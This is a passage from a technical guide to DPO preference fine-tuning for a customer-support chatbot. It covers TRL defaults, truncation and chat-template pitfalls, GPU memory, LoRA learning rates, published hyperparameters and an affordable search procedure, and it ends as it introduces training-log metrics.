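These tools check the form of a dataset but not its content. For example, Together AI's *Preference fine-tuning* requires each answer to be exactly one assistant message. If the shop's script swapped the chosen and rejected columns, the file would still pass this check. The loss would fall normally, but the bot would learn to prefer the rejected answers, such as sending customers with broken headphones to the terms and conditions.

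The team also has to decide what the bot should do, such as how much to apologise and when to pass a customer to staff, because no library has defaults for this. TRL also does not produce new preference pairs as the model improves. According to Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, which lists the settings of published methods, users have to program the repeated rounds of sampling and training themselves.

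The team must also do most of the testing itself. Thinking Machines provides a command that runs standard benchmarks on the tuned model, and its example uses IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions. Microsoft's sample asks the tuned model to explain machine learning in simple terms and prints the reply. Neither check would show that a shop's bot had started promising refunds for 45-day-old purchases. A TRL run does not test refusals. A vendor may screen tuned models for general harms, but it cannot know that a particular bot should not diagnose an earache.

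Hugging Face acknowledges that training is too often "driven by vibes" and plans to have TRL issue automatic warnings. Its examples, such as unused GPU memory or a learning rate that is too high, concern the training process, so a team using TRL will still have to judge for itself how the model behaves.

### The settings behind a short script

TRL's shortest DPO example trains Qwen3 0.6B on a version of UltraFeedback already arranged in pairs. The script specifies no training settings, so TRL uses its defaults. The table lists the most important ones, taken from the manual for TRL's development version when 1.10 was the latest stable release.

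| Setting | Default | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | "sigmoid" | The original DPO loss, summed over each answer's tokens |
| Beta | 0.1 | A higher value would hold the policy closer to the reference model |
| Learning rate | 0.000001 (1e-6) | Falls in a straight line to zero, with no warm-up |
| Epochs | 3 | Training uses every pair three times |
| Batch size | 8 pairs per GPU | The total depends on the number of GPUs |
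| Maximum length | 1,024 tokens | Covers the prompt and one answer; TRL cuts off the end |
| Precision | 32-bit weights | Twice the memory of 16-bit weights |
| Parameters trained | All | LoRA only if the user asks for it |
| Evaluation | None | No test on pairs kept out of training |
| Checkpoints | Every 500 updates | TRL keeps all of them |

The example also uses data without reasoning to train a model that can reason before it answers. Anyone adapting the script for a reasoning chatbot should correct this mismatch first.

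Without held-out pairs, a team cannot tell whether the model has learned a preference or memorised the dataset. Together AI also runs no evaluations by default. In both cases, the team has to set some pairs aside and switch evaluation on.

### From 62,000 pairs to 23,000 updates

The example's dataset has about 62,000 pairs. On one GPU, TRL changes the model's parameters after every 8 pairs, so three epochs take

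62,000 ÷ 8 × 3 ≈ 23,250 updates

Developers of published models more often make one pass with a much larger batch. With 128 pairs per update, as in the comparison of five datasets by Djuhera and colleagues, one epoch takes

62,000 ÷ 128 ≈ 480 updates

The default run therefore makes about 48 times as many updates and uses three times the computation. The AdamW optimizer rescales its steps, so an update based on 8 pairs can move the parameters about as far as one based on 128. Many of the small-batch updates will partly cancel each other out, but the policy still has much more opportunity to drift from its starting point.

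Small batches also make each update more vulnerable to wrong labels. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, at least half the pairs in a batch of 8 will be mislabeled about 11 percent of the time, but this almost never happens in a batch of 128.

The result also depends on the hardware. On eight GPUs, the same script uses 64 pairs per update and makes about 2,900 updates, so moving it from one GPU to a larger machine changes the training even if the script stays the same. Gradient accumulation adds up the gradients from several small batches before each parameter update, and adjusting the number of accumulation steps keeps the total batch size the same on both machines. With 8 pairs at a time on each GPU, a batch of 128 takes 16 steps on one GPU and 2 steps on eight.

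With only 2,000 pairs, TRL's defaults make 750 updates on one GPU, while one epoch at a batch size of 128 makes about 16, probably too few to change the chatbot much. A team with a few thousand pairs might therefore do better with settings closer to the defaults than with those copied from a large project.

Long runs can also fill a disk. TRL saves 46 checkpoints during a run of 23,250 updates. Each contains the weights and the optimizer's state, which together take about 12 bytes per parameter in 32-bit training. For full fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter model, each checkpoint would take about 96 gigabytes, and all 46 would take about 4.4 terabytes. The user can limit how many checkpoints TRL keeps.

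### When the answer falls outside the window

The limit of 1,024 tokens applies to the prompt and the answer together. If they are longer, TRL keeps the start and discards the rest, so it cuts the answer before it cuts any of the prompt.

A support bot can reach the limit quickly. If the shop's system prompt takes 300 tokens, the retrieved returns policy 600, and the customer's messages 100, only 24 tokens are left for the answer. The reply that offers a refund for the broken headphones would stop partway through its last sentence, while the shorter reply about terms and conditions would fit.

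In this pair, only the rejected answer still has the token that marks the end of the bot's turn. DPO lowers the probability of that token as part of the rejected answer, and the chosen answer can't offset this because it was cut off before its own end token. If this happens in many pairs, the bot may learn to keep writing when it should stop.

If the prompt alone has more than 1,024 tokens, truncation removes both answers entirely. The two shortened texts are then identical, so the margin stays at zero and the model learns nothing from the pair. The run doesn't crash, and the only symptom may be a loss that falls more slowly than expected.

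Before training, the team should count the tokens in every prompt with each of its answers, using the tokenizer of the model it will train. It can then raise the limit to fit the longest example or remove the few unusually long ones. TRL also lets the team remove the limit, which Hugging Face recommends for models that process images, because cutting an example short may remove part of an image and cause an error.

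Together AI's default length limit is the longest that the model and training method allow. Amazon lets customers choose any limit from 256 to 131,072 tokens, and SageMaker shortens any text that exceeds it.

### Chat-template errors

A mistake with the chat template can also damage every example without stopping the run. TRL applies the model's own template if the dataset stores each conversation as a list of messages with roles such as user and assistant. It doesn't apply the template to prompts and answers stored as plain text, so that text must already include the template's formatting. If a team supplies plain customer messages instead, the chat model will be trained without the turn markers that are present when it is used.

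Two steps that are each correct on their own can duplicate the start token. Many tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, automatically add a token that marks the start of the text. Some chat templates, including Llama 3's, also contain that token. If a script applies the template and then runs the tokenizer with its default settings, every example begins with two start tokens.

The chatbot will normally receive only one in use. The model may work despite this difference, but the team has no reason to risk it. The training loss is unlikely to reveal the fault, because DPO compares the policy with a reference model that receives the same faulty text.

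A missing end token has more visible effects. A chat model ends its reply by producing this token, and the chatbot software then stops generating text. If the training answers lack the token, preference training doesn't teach the model when to stop, and it may start adding an unnecessary paragraph or writing the customer's next message itself.

Padding, like truncation, can leave the end token out of training. Software pads short examples with filler tokens so that all the examples in a batch have the same length. If a tokenizer has no padding token, TRL uses the end token instead. This is safe as long as the code keeps track of where the real answer ends, but a home-made script that ignores every padding token will also ignore the genuine end token.

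A team can also choose the wrong template. One of Axolotl's sample DPO configurations uses ChatML, a layout found in many Qwen models. If someone switches the model to Llama 3 but leaves the dataset type unchanged, they will train it on turn markers that Llama 3 doesn't use. Axolotl has separate dataset types for Llama 3, and others that use a chat template. Its *Config Reference* lists the template stored with the model as the default, and Axolotl reports an error if there isn't one.

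Some templates insert a standard system message when the conversation has none. If the shop leaves its own system prompt out of the preference pairs, the bot may train under a different instruction from the one it will receive in use. Axolotl's developers point out that removing system messages from the dataset does not prevent this, because the template adds the message.

The team can find nearly all of these errors by turning the tokens of a few prepared examples back into text, with the special tokens visible, and comparing the result with the exact text that the live chatbot sends to the model. Each example should have one start token and one system message, and every answer should end with the end-of-turn token. The check takes a few minutes and is worth repeating whenever the team changes the model or updates the library.

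### Memory for a model with 8 billion parameters

Full fine-tuning needs 16 bytes per parameter: 4 each for the weight, its gradient, and the two running averages that AdamW uses to set the size of each step. The reference model adds 4 bytes per parameter because it needs only weights. The table shows the totals in gigabytes for 8 billion parameters.

| | Full, 32-bit | Full, 16-bit | LoRA, 32-bit | LoRA, 16-bit |
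|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy weights | 32 | 16 | 32 | 16 |
| Gradients | 32 | 16 | Under 1 | Under 1 |
| Optimizer averages | 64 | 32 | Under 1 | Under 1 |
| Reference model | 32 | 16 | None | None |
| Total | 160 | 80 | About 33 | About 17 |

TRL's defaults match the first column, or the third if the user adds LoRA. An 8-billion-parameter model therefore won't fit on an 80-gigabyte GPU with the default script. The user has to split it across several GPUs, reduce the precision or use LoRA.

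Measurements by Obozov and colleagues agree well with the 16-bit estimate. They ran full DPO on a single GPU with 96 gigabytes of memory. torchtune needed 82 gigabytes for Llama 3.1 8B and 91 for Qwen3 8B. Axolotl ran out of memory until they switched it to an optimizer that stores its averages in 8 bits, which brought its use down to 68 and 70 gigabytes respectively.

torchtune was also three to four times as fast, at about 745 tokens a second for Llama against Axolotl's 249. The two runs used different optimizers, and torchtune's own developers carried out the test, so other setups may show a smaller difference. At torchtune's speed, one epoch of 62 million tokens would take about 23 hours. TRL's default of three epochs would take almost three days on the same machine.

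The table leaves out the working memory for the text itself. For every token it processes, a language model produces a score for each entry in its vocabulary. Llama 3.1's vocabulary has about 128,000 entries. Eight pairs contain 16 answers, so with 1,024 tokens for each prompt and answer, one set of scores at 16 bits takes

16 × 1,024 × 128,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 4.2 gigabytes

Training can need several arrays of this size at once. When a run is slightly too large for the GPU, the simplest remedy is to process one or two pairs at a time and add accumulation steps to keep the total batch size unchanged. TRL already saves some working memory by default because it recomputes intermediate results rather than storing them.

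### Why 32-bit weights can be worth the memory

Halving the precision to 16 bits would save 80 gigabytes, but it can stop the model from learning because DPO's learning rates are so low. In bfloat16, the usual 16-bit format, a weight close to 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.0001. An AdamW update at TRL's default learning rate is about 0.000001, a hundredth of that step, so adding it to the weight and rounding to the nearest available number gives the original weight again. Only very small weights will change.

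A 32-bit weight can easily record such an update, so TRL's default is safe for full fine-tuning, though it uses more memory. To save memory, a team can keep the policy's weights in 32 bits and load only the reference model in 16 bits, or compute the reference model's log-probabilities in advance.

LoRA never changes the large weight matrices, so loading them in 16 bits loses no updates. It saves about 16 gigabytes and should have little effect on the result, provided the small trainable matrices stay in 32 bits. The user has to request 16-bit loading, because TRL loads a model in 32 bits when the script gives only its name.

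### How LoRA replaces the reference copy

In an ordinary layer, the model multiplies its input *x* by a matrix of weights *W*. LoRA adds two narrow matrices, *A* and *B*, whose product has the same shape as *W*:

output = *W*x + *s* × *BA*x

Here *s* is a fixed scaling factor. Training changes only *A* and *B*. Because *B* starts as all zeros, the added term is zero at first and the policy is identical to the original model.

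When DPO needs the reference model's probabilities, the software leaves out the added term and runs the original weights alone. It puts the term back to get the policy's probabilities. Using one set of weights for both models saves memory but not computation, because the software still has to process each pair twice.

The added matrices are small. Using them at rank 16 (the width of the narrow matrices) on every weight matrix inside the layers of Llama 3.1 8B adds about 42 million trainable parameters, half a percent of the total. At 16 bytes per parameter, they take about 0.7 gigabytes during training.

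If the model already has a LoRA adapter from SFT, a script that switches off every adapter would compare the policy with the model as it was before SFT, and DPO would keep the bot close to the wrong model. According to its documentation, TRL uses the model as it was immediately before DPO. Someone who writes their own training code can avoid the problem by merging the SFT adapter into the main weights first.

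Adding LoRA to TRL's example takes one more line, but that line leaves the learning rate at the default of 0.000001. On the same page, Hugging Face recommends about 0.00001 for adapters, which is ten times higher. Because LoRA's *B* matrix starts at zero and each update is roughly proportional to the learning rate, the adapter will grow about ten times more slowly at the default than at the recommended rate. A team could easily conclude from such a run that its preference pairs don't work.

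### The same settings in other tools

The table compares DPO settings in five tools. The values for TRL and Together AI are defaults, while the others come from the vendors' own examples, which many users will copy.

| Tool | Type of value | Beta | Learning rate | Epochs | Maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRL | Default | 0.1 | 0.000001 | 3 | 1,024 tokens |
| Together AI | Default | 0.1 | 0.00001 | 1 | The model's maximum |
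| SageMaker | Example | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 2 | Chosen by the user |
| Tinker | Example | 0.1 | 0.00001 | Not given | Not given |
| Microsoft Foundry | Example | Not given | Multiplier of 1 | 3 | Not given |

The learning rates differ less than they seem to, because TRL's lower rate is for full fine-tuning and the others are for LoRA. Together AI uses LoRA by default, Amazon's example uses it, and Tinker offers only LoRA. Their rate of 0.00001 agrees with Hugging Face's advice for adapters.

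Beta varies more. Together AI recommends values from 0.05 to 0.9 and uses 0.2 in its examples. Amazon SageMaker accepts only 0.001 to 0.1, so a team that moves there from Together AI may find that its old value is not allowed. Amazon also calls the setting "adam_beta", although it has nothing to do with the Adam optimizer. TRL has two settings with almost the same name that do belong to the optimizer, and changing one by mistake would leave DPO's beta at its default of 0.1.

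Microsoft's example sets the learning rate as a multiple of an unstated value, so a user cannot reproduce the run in another tool. It also omits beta, which defaults to "auto" in the OpenAI job format that the example follows, letting the service choose. The batch size is 1, which would mean 186,000 updates over three epochs of 62,000 pairs. Microsoft probably intended it for a small demonstration file.

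Settings from published papers also need checking before use. In Hugging Face's list, most DPO variants have batches of 32 to 128 pairs and learning rates between 0.0000002 and 0.000005, but the entry for IPO has a learning rate of 0.01, which is 10,000 times TRL's default. That value comes from the IPO paper's experiments on toy problems with only a few possible answers, and it would quickly ruin a language model. Hugging Face also often enters a paper's total batch size as the number of pairs per GPU, so copying 64 from the list onto a machine with eight GPUs gives a batch of 512.

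### What the defaults get right

TRL's values for beta (0.1) and the learning rate (0.000001) come from Rafailov and colleagues, who used them in most of their original experiments. Several other tools default to the same beta, including swift, a training library from Alibaba's ModelScope platform. TRL's script differs mainly in batch size, using 8 pairs per update on a single GPU where Rafailov and colleagues used 64. It also starts at the full learning rate, whereas they raised the rate gradually over the first 150 updates.

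A DPO implementation written from scratch can mistakenly include the prompt's tokens in the loss, let the reference model change, or leave on dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and would make two identical models give different probabilities. A run with any of these faults may still finish, and its loss may still fall. TRL avoids all three by default, and many users have had the chance to find its remaining bugs.

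For a first run, it therefore makes sense to use TRL's trainer with its default loss and beta, but to set the maximum length, total batch size, number of epochs, precision and evaluation data explicitly. With LoRA, it makes sense to set the learning rate too. Writing these values into the script also keeps them from changing if a later version of TRL has different defaults.

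## Setting the learning rate, beta and training length

The learning rate, beta and the number of updates largely determine how far a DPO run moves a model. Most teams copy these values from a library or a published recipe. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026) tests how well that works in 142 DPO training runs with different settings.

The experiments used five sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and three Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion. After SFT, each model trained on about 259,000 pairs from Dolci Instruct DPO, the dataset made for Olmo 3. Every model was tested with the same nine combinations of three learning rates (1e-6, 2e-6 and 4e-6) and three betas (0.01, 0.02 and 0.04), and the Qwen models with some extra ones. In training scripts, 1e-6 means 0.000001. All runs used the original DPO loss in TRL, with 128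 pairs per update and one epoch.

The researchers scored the results on eleven benchmarks. In the four chat tests, two LLM judges, one from Alibaba and one from Google, separately compared answers to open-ended questions. The seven static tests have fixed answers or rules and cover subjects such as school science and mathematics.

### What a bad setting costs

On the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best setting scored about 295 Elo points above the worst. Elo is a rating scale from chess, in which a lead of *d* points gives an expected win rate of

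1 / (1 + 10<sup>−d/400</sup>)

A lead of 295 points means winning 84.5 percent of comparisons. DPO's gain over the SFT model was only 176 points, or a 73.3 percent win rate. The worst setting left the model roughly 120 points below its starting point, so skipping DPO would have been better for customers.

### Why the lowest validation loss is a poor guide

Choosing the setting with the lowest loss on held-out pairs worked poorly in a test by Mahadik and colleagues, who kept 1,300 pairs out of training. They measured regret on a scale where 0 is the best setting tried on a model and 1 is the worst. Choosing by loss gave an average regret of 0.50 on the static tests, 0.62 on the chat tests and 0.53 on all eleven. Choosing at random would give 0.5 if the scores were spread evenly between best and worst. On the smallest model, the setting with the lowest loss had the worst chat scores.

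Losses from runs with different betas are not comparable. In *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, Kruzhilov (2026) notes that if someone lowers beta and raises the learning rate in proportion, the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' changes in log-probability can grow enough to offset the lower beta. In some of Kruzhilov's experiments, runs paired in this way had almost identical loss curves, but one policy ended up several times further from the reference model than the other.

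Comparing only runs with the same beta does not solve the problem. Mahadik and colleagues measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. With beta fixed, the correlation between low loss and high overall scores was −0.67 on the smallest model, 0.67 on the largest, and between 0.05 and 0.33 on the others. They also tried reward accuracy, the share of training pairs in which the chosen answer has the higher implicit reward. It ranked the settings almost perfectly on the two smallest models but was nearly useless or misleading on the three larger ones.

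The held-out loss measures how well the policy tells the preferred answer from the rejected one, in pairs that mostly came from other models. Users see only the answers the policy writes, and those can get worse while the loss improves.

In a preliminary experiment, the researchers used a search program to minimize held-out loss directly, with 20 runs for each model size. The settings it found had an average regret of 0.16 on the static tests but 0.39 on the chat tests. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, they ranked 16th out of 18 on the chat tests. A team should therefore choose its settings by testing the model's answers, though held-out loss is still worth recording because it can reveal faults in a run.

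### Which tests to choose by

The settings that did best on one chat test mostly did well on the others. The average correlation between two chat tests was 0.47 to 0.84, depending on the size of the Qwen model. Between two static tests, it was −0.10 to 0.27. The low correlation between static tests is partly expected, since skill at arithmetic has little to do with avoiding common misconceptions. But a team that tunes for one static test may choose a poor setting for another.

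The table gives the best learning rate and beta that Mahadik and colleagues found for each Qwen model.

| Parameters | All eleven tests | Chat tests | Static tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4e-6, 0.01 | 8e-6, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.04 |
| 1.7 billion | 8e-6, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.02 | 8e-6, 0.01 |
| 4 billion | 2e-6, 0.01 | 4e-7, 0.01 | 2e-6, 0.01 |
| 8 billion | 1e-6, 0.01 | 4e-7, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.01 |
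| 14 billion | 4e-7, 0.01 | 4e-7, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.02 |

For models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, the best learning rate for the static tests was ten times the best one for chat. A business tuning a support bot should therefore choose the learning rate that produces the best-judged replies to its own customers' questions, and use a few static tests to check that the model has not lost other abilities.

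The choice of judge made little difference on models with at least 1.7 billion parameters, where the two judges' overall rankings correlated at 0.90 to 0.98. On the smallest model the correlation was −0.27, perhaps because its answers differed too little for the judges to tell them apart. A single chat test can also rank the settings differently from the others. On Llama 3.1 8B, AlpacaEval's ranking correlated at −0.17 to −0.42 with those of the other three chat tests, which were all similar. Averaging several tests partly protects against this.

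### Why settings don't carry over

Tuning the settings on a small model can save money, but the best ones may work poorly on a larger model from the same family. When Mahadik and colleagues took the best of the nine shared settings for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen and used it on the 4-billion-parameter one, it was practically the worst of the nine, with a regret of 0.997. The setting chosen on the 0.6-billion-parameter model did better on the 8-billion-parameter one, with a regret of 0.29, even though the difference in size was much greater. On the chat tests, the rankings of the settings were broadly similar across the three larger models and across the two smallest, but the rankings of the two groups were negatively correlated.

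Reusing another model's settings can damage some skills even when the average score rises. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a technical report from the Swiss AI Initiative, describes using the same settings to train an 8-billion- and a 70-billion-parameter model with online DPO, in which the model keeps writing new answers for a judge to score. At 70 billion parameters, the average score rose from 46.3 to 47.6 because the model followed instructions better, but its coding score fell from 60.5 to 44.3 and its mathematics score from 27.2 to 20.7. Cutting the learning rate from 5e-6 to 2e-6 and raising beta from 0.1 to 0.25 avoided both losses and gave an average of 49.1.

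Settings don't transfer reliably between model families. Of the nine settings tested on both Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, those that ranked higher on one model tended to rank lower on the other (correlation −0.40). *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) also reports that the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 needed much higher learning rates than the Tulu 3 recipe used for Llama 3.1.

Changing the dataset can matter just as much. Mahadik and colleagues repeated the nine settings on all five Qwen models with 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. At 8 and 14 billion parameters, the best setting for Dolci was the worst for UltraFeedback, and vice versa. This weakens Djuhera and colleagues' ranking of five datasets, which used the same training settings for all of them.

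The length of the run may explain part of the reversal. An AdamW update moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, so the peak learning rate multiplied by the number of updates gives a rough upper limit on how far the weights can travel. For the winning settings at 8 and 14 billion parameters, these products are nearly equal:

Dolci: 1e-6 × 2,031 updates ≈ 0.0020

UltraFeedback: 4e-6 × 469 updates ≈ 0.0019

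UltraFeedback has fewer pairs, so the model needed a higher learning rate to change as much during training. This can't be the whole explanation, because at 0.6 billion parameters the same setting worked best on both datasets. The best settings for UltraFeedback used the highest learning rate tested, so an even higher one might have done better.

### How low beta should go

A beta of 0.01 gave the best overall score on every Qwen model trained on Dolci. Mahadik and colleagues did not test the common default of 0.1 in their main experiments, so this result is not strong evidence against it. Their shared grid stopped at 0.04, and the highest beta they tried on any model was 0.08. Because 0.01 was the lowest value in the grid, the best beta could be lower. They trained each setting only once, so some of the differences between neighbouring settings are probably due to chance.

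Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* reports the opposite result for SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model that can answer with or without reasoning. The developers tried betas from 0.01 to 0.99 and found that 0.1 worked best, while lower values made the model worse than it was after SFT. They used APO-zero, a variant of DPO that acts on each answer separately, which may explain the difference. They also describe a lower beta as keeping the model closer to the reference model, the reverse of the usual meaning, so their reported values are more reliable than their explanation of them.

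Kruzhilov's analysis shows that lowering beta eventually stops working. Beta also multiplies the gradient, so a very small beta makes every update weak. Suppose training on a pair effectively ends when its gradient falls below a small tolerance, τ. The gap between the two answers' changes in log-probability then stops growing at

gap = (1/β) × log(β/τ − 1)

Kruzhilov trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on HelpSteer3 with plain gradient descent and estimated the tolerance τ at about 0.0006. The formula then gives a gap of 51 for a beta of 0.1 and 275 for a beta of 0.01, with a peak of about 464 for a beta near 0.0028. If beta is below 0.0012, the gradient is under the tolerance from the start and the model barely moves. The experiments showed roughly the same pattern, as the policy moved further from the reference model with a beta of 0.002 than with 0.01, and hardly at all with 0.0005.

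AdamW hides most of this effect, but Kruzhilov found that it returns when beta is very small. Beta values between 0.01 and 0.1 are therefore sensible for most teams. Beta and the learning rate should be tuned together, because changing one can alter the best value of the other.

### What published recipes use

The table lists settings from published models. All except Tulu 2 and SmolLM3 used length-normalized DPO.

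| Model | Beta | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 | 0.1 | 5e-7 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 5 | 5e-7 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 5 | 2e-7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.1 | 1e-6 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 5 | 1e-6 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 5 | 8e-8 |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 5 | 7e-8 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B, offline stage | 25 | 1e-6 |

Most of the variation in beta comes from length normalization. If answers average 300 tokens, Tulu 3's beta of 5 corresponds to about 0.017 in the original loss, and the 25 in *Apertus 1.5* corresponds to about 0.08. Tulu 3's converted value is within the range that Mahadik and colleagues tested. Copying a beta of 5 into a script that uses the original loss would constrain the policy about 300 times more tightly than Tulu 3's recipe does.

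The Apertus developers also compared normalized betas of 50 and 100 on an earlier 8-billion-parameter model. The lower beta gave an average score 1.1 to 1.3 points higher at each of three learning rates. For 300-token answers, these values correspond to unnormalized betas of about 0.17 and 0.33, so the result is consistent with keeping beta at or below 0.1.

The learning rates differ for several reasons. In *Tulu 3*, the Allen Institute lowered the rate for its 70-billion-parameter model because developers commonly do so for large models during SFT. The starting point matters too. Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter Think and Instruct models used the same loss and beta, but the Think model's learning rate was less than a tenth of the Instruct model's. The two started from different checkpoints and trained on different pairs, and the Think model's answers include long reasoning. Such a low rate would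 probably change an ordinary support bot very little.

Even among models of similar size trained with the original DPO loss, the best learning rate can differ by a factor of three. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a search led to rates of 1e-7 for Mistral 7B and 3e-7 for both Llama 3.1 8B and a 7B OLMo model.

Hugging Face recommends trying DPO learning rates 5 to 20 times lower than the one used for SFT. This worked for SmolLM3, where rates above a tenth of the SFT rate worsened the model's extended-reasoning answers. In the Qwen experiments by Mahadik and colleagues, several of the best settings fell outside the recommended range. They used an SFT rate of 3e-5, and the DPO rates with the best overall scores ranged from about 4 times lower at 1.7 billion parameters to 75 times lower at 14 billion.

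### Batch size and number of epochs

A team should set the batch size before searching for a learning rate, because batch size changes the number of updates. Published recipes mostly use batches of 32 or 128 pairs, and 32 is more practical for a dataset of a few thousand pairs.

Some developers of small models use smaller batches. *SmolTulu* (2024) describes a model trained with 12 pairs per update and a learning rate of 8e-7. Its ratio of learning rate to batch size was about 17 times that of Tulu 3 8B. Its developers thought small models might need larger updates per example to learn from preferences, especially for reasoning.

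Early DPO models were often trained for more epochs than is now usual. Ivison and colleagues used three for Tulu 2 and Pan and colleagues used two, whereas Geng and colleagues and Mahadik and colleagues used one. However, the recipes with more epochs had fewer pairs. With about 62,000 pairs in batches of 32, three epochs at Tulu 2's learning rate make the product of learning rate and number of updates about 0.003. For one epoch of Tulu 3's 273,000 pairs in batches of 128, it is about 0.001. Both are close to the 0.002 of the best Qwen settings above. TRL's defaults would give about 0.023 on the same 62,000 pairs and a single GPU, although many of the small-batch updates would partly cancel out.

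More training can lower performance. When the Allen Institute varied the learning rate and the number of preference pairs for *Olmo 3*, scores rose to a peak and then fell, and the location of the peak depended on the task. The SmolLM3 developers tried between 2,000 and 340,000 pairs. Performance was broadly stable, and the smaller sets still improved on the SFT model, but performance with extended reasoning fell beyond 100,000 pairs.

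One epoch is therefore a good starting point for a dataset with tens of thousands of pairs. With a few thousand, the model may need two or three epochs to change enough. The team can save a checkpoint after each epoch and keep the one that gives the best answers.

### Learning rate and rank for LoRA

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) supports Hugging Face's recommendation to use a learning rate ten times higher for LoRA than for full fine-tuning. Across 14 Llama and Qwen models tuned both ways with SFT, the best rate for LoRA was 9.8 times the best rate for full fine-tuning, and the ratio did not depend on model size. For runs of under about 100 updates, the researchers suggest a ratio closer to 15. In a separate guide, Thinking Machines Lab notes that people often forget to raise the rate when they switch to LoRA.

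The rank affects the best learning rate much less. LoRA usually multiplies its added matrices by a constant divided by the rank, which keeps early updates the same size at any rank. In the Thinking Machines experiments, the best learning rate changed by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512. But the effect of rank depends on how the software scales and initializes the matrices. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) finds that the best rate stays roughly constant in some configurations and halves when the rank doubles in others. A team that changes the rank should check the scaling rule before reusing a learning rate.

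Where the team adds the matrices matters more than their rank. Many early LoRA users adapted only the attention layers, which let a model relate one token to others. Thinking Machines got much better results by including the feed-forward layers, which hold most of the parameters. Adapting only the feed-forward layers at rank 128 beat adapting only the attention layers at rank 256, with about as many trainable parameters. LoRA also lost more quality than full fine-tuning when the batch was large, and a higher rank did not help. This is another reason to prefer 32 pairs per update to 128.

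These experiments covered SFT and reinforcement learning but not DPO. In reinforcement learning, even rank 1 matched full fine-tuning. The researchers attribute this to each sampled answer providing only about one bit of information, far less than the adapter can store. A preference label also carries at most one bit, so a modest rank should be enough to learn which answer was preferred. However, the argument only partly applies to DPO, which can also learn from the wording of the answers, especially if other models wrote them.

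*Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (Yang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning for DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, Mistral 7B had a length-corrected win rate of 6.2 percent with LoRA and 9.7 percent with full fine-tuning. For Llama 2 13B, the rates were 5.1 and 8.0 percent. LoRA also scored lower on Arena-Hard for both models. On MT-Bench it scored slightly higher for Mistral but much lower for Llama. A learning rate that was too low for LoRA would produce much the same pattern, so the results don't prove that LoRA is worse at DPO. Still, a team shouldn't assume that LoRA will match full fine-tuning, and should include the learning rate in its search.

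### A search that a small team can afford

Because settings transfer so badly, a team has to search for them on the model and data it will use. Stopping most of the runs early makes the search take less compute. Mahadik and colleagues compared the ranking of settings 30 percent of the way through training with the final ranking. On all eleven tests, the correlation was 0.85 to 0.90 for Qwen models of up to 4 billion parameters, 0.76 at 8 billion and 0.63 at 14 billion. At 4 billion, the setting that ranked first at 30 percent also ranked first at the end.

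Stopping much earlier is riskier. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback, the chat ranking's correlation with the final ranking was only 0.08 after 20 percent of the run, but 0.72 after 30 percent.

For full fine-tuning with about 60,000 pairs, a reasonable grid combines learning rates of 5e-7, 1.5e-6 and 4.5e-6 with betas of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The betas include the usual default and the value that did best in the Qwen experiments. Leaving out 0.03 reduces the grid from nine settings to six. For LoRA, the learning rates should be ten times higher. With four times as many pairs, the learning rates should be about a third as high, because the run has more updates.

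1. Fix the data, batch size, number of epochs and maximum length, and use the same random seed for every run.
2. Set the learning-rate schedule for the full run, then stop at 30 percent. If the script instead treats the short run as complete, the learning rate will fall to zero by the end, and the result will not match an early checkpoint of the full run.
3. Have each model answer the same set of customer questions, and let a judge compare the answers with those of the starting model. Run two or three static tests as well.
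4. Continue the best two runs to the end from their saved checkpoints, including the optimizer's state. If the leader has the highest or lowest learning rate in the grid, try one more value beyond it first.
5. Compare both finished models with the starting model, and keep the starting model if neither is better.

Finishing two runs reduces the risk of choosing a setting that learns quickly but does worse later. If the two finished models perform similarly, the team can repeat both runs with another seed to see whether the difference is more than chance.

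Searching nine settings takes as much computation as 4.1 full runs, counting 9 × 0.3 for the short runs and 2 × 0.7 to finish the best two. Searching six takes 3.2. In the compute records of Mahadik and colleagues, a full run of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 60,000 pairs takes about 19 hours on one H100, a data-centre GPU. At that rate, nine settings would take about 78 GPU-hours and six about 61. Testing one checkpoint on all eleven benchmarks with both judges took them roughly one GPU-hour, so testing adds about 10 hours. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, the total is about $265 for nine settings and $210 for six.

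The cost grows with the amount of text. On the larger Dolci dataset, a full run of an 8-billion-parameter model took 86 to 105 GPU-hours, so the same nine-setting search would cost between $1,100 and $1,300. Thinking Machines estimates that LoRA needs about two thirds of the computation of full fine-tuning, but DPO's pass through the reference model takes the same computation either way, so LoRA saves closer to a quarter than a third.

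More elaborate search methods would not help much with this much computation. Mahadik and colleagues used their results to simulate programs that choose each new setting based on how earlier ones performed. None did detectably better than choosing settings at random when given the computation of about two full runs, though most did with about 16 runs' worth.

A team with only 5,000 preference pairs doesn't need to stop any runs early. Training an 8-billion-parameter model for one epoch would take about 1.6 GPU-hours, so the team could finish all nine settings in about 14 GPU-hours, for roughly $43 plus the cost of testing.

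## Reading the training run and recognising failures

During training, the library logs a set of numbers every few updates. These can reveal a broken run within minutes, but someone has to read the chatbot's answers from several points in the run to tell whether they are getting better.

### What a healthy log looks like

The table lists the main quantities that Hugging Face's TRL records. The values for later in the run are rules of thumb for the original DPO loss.

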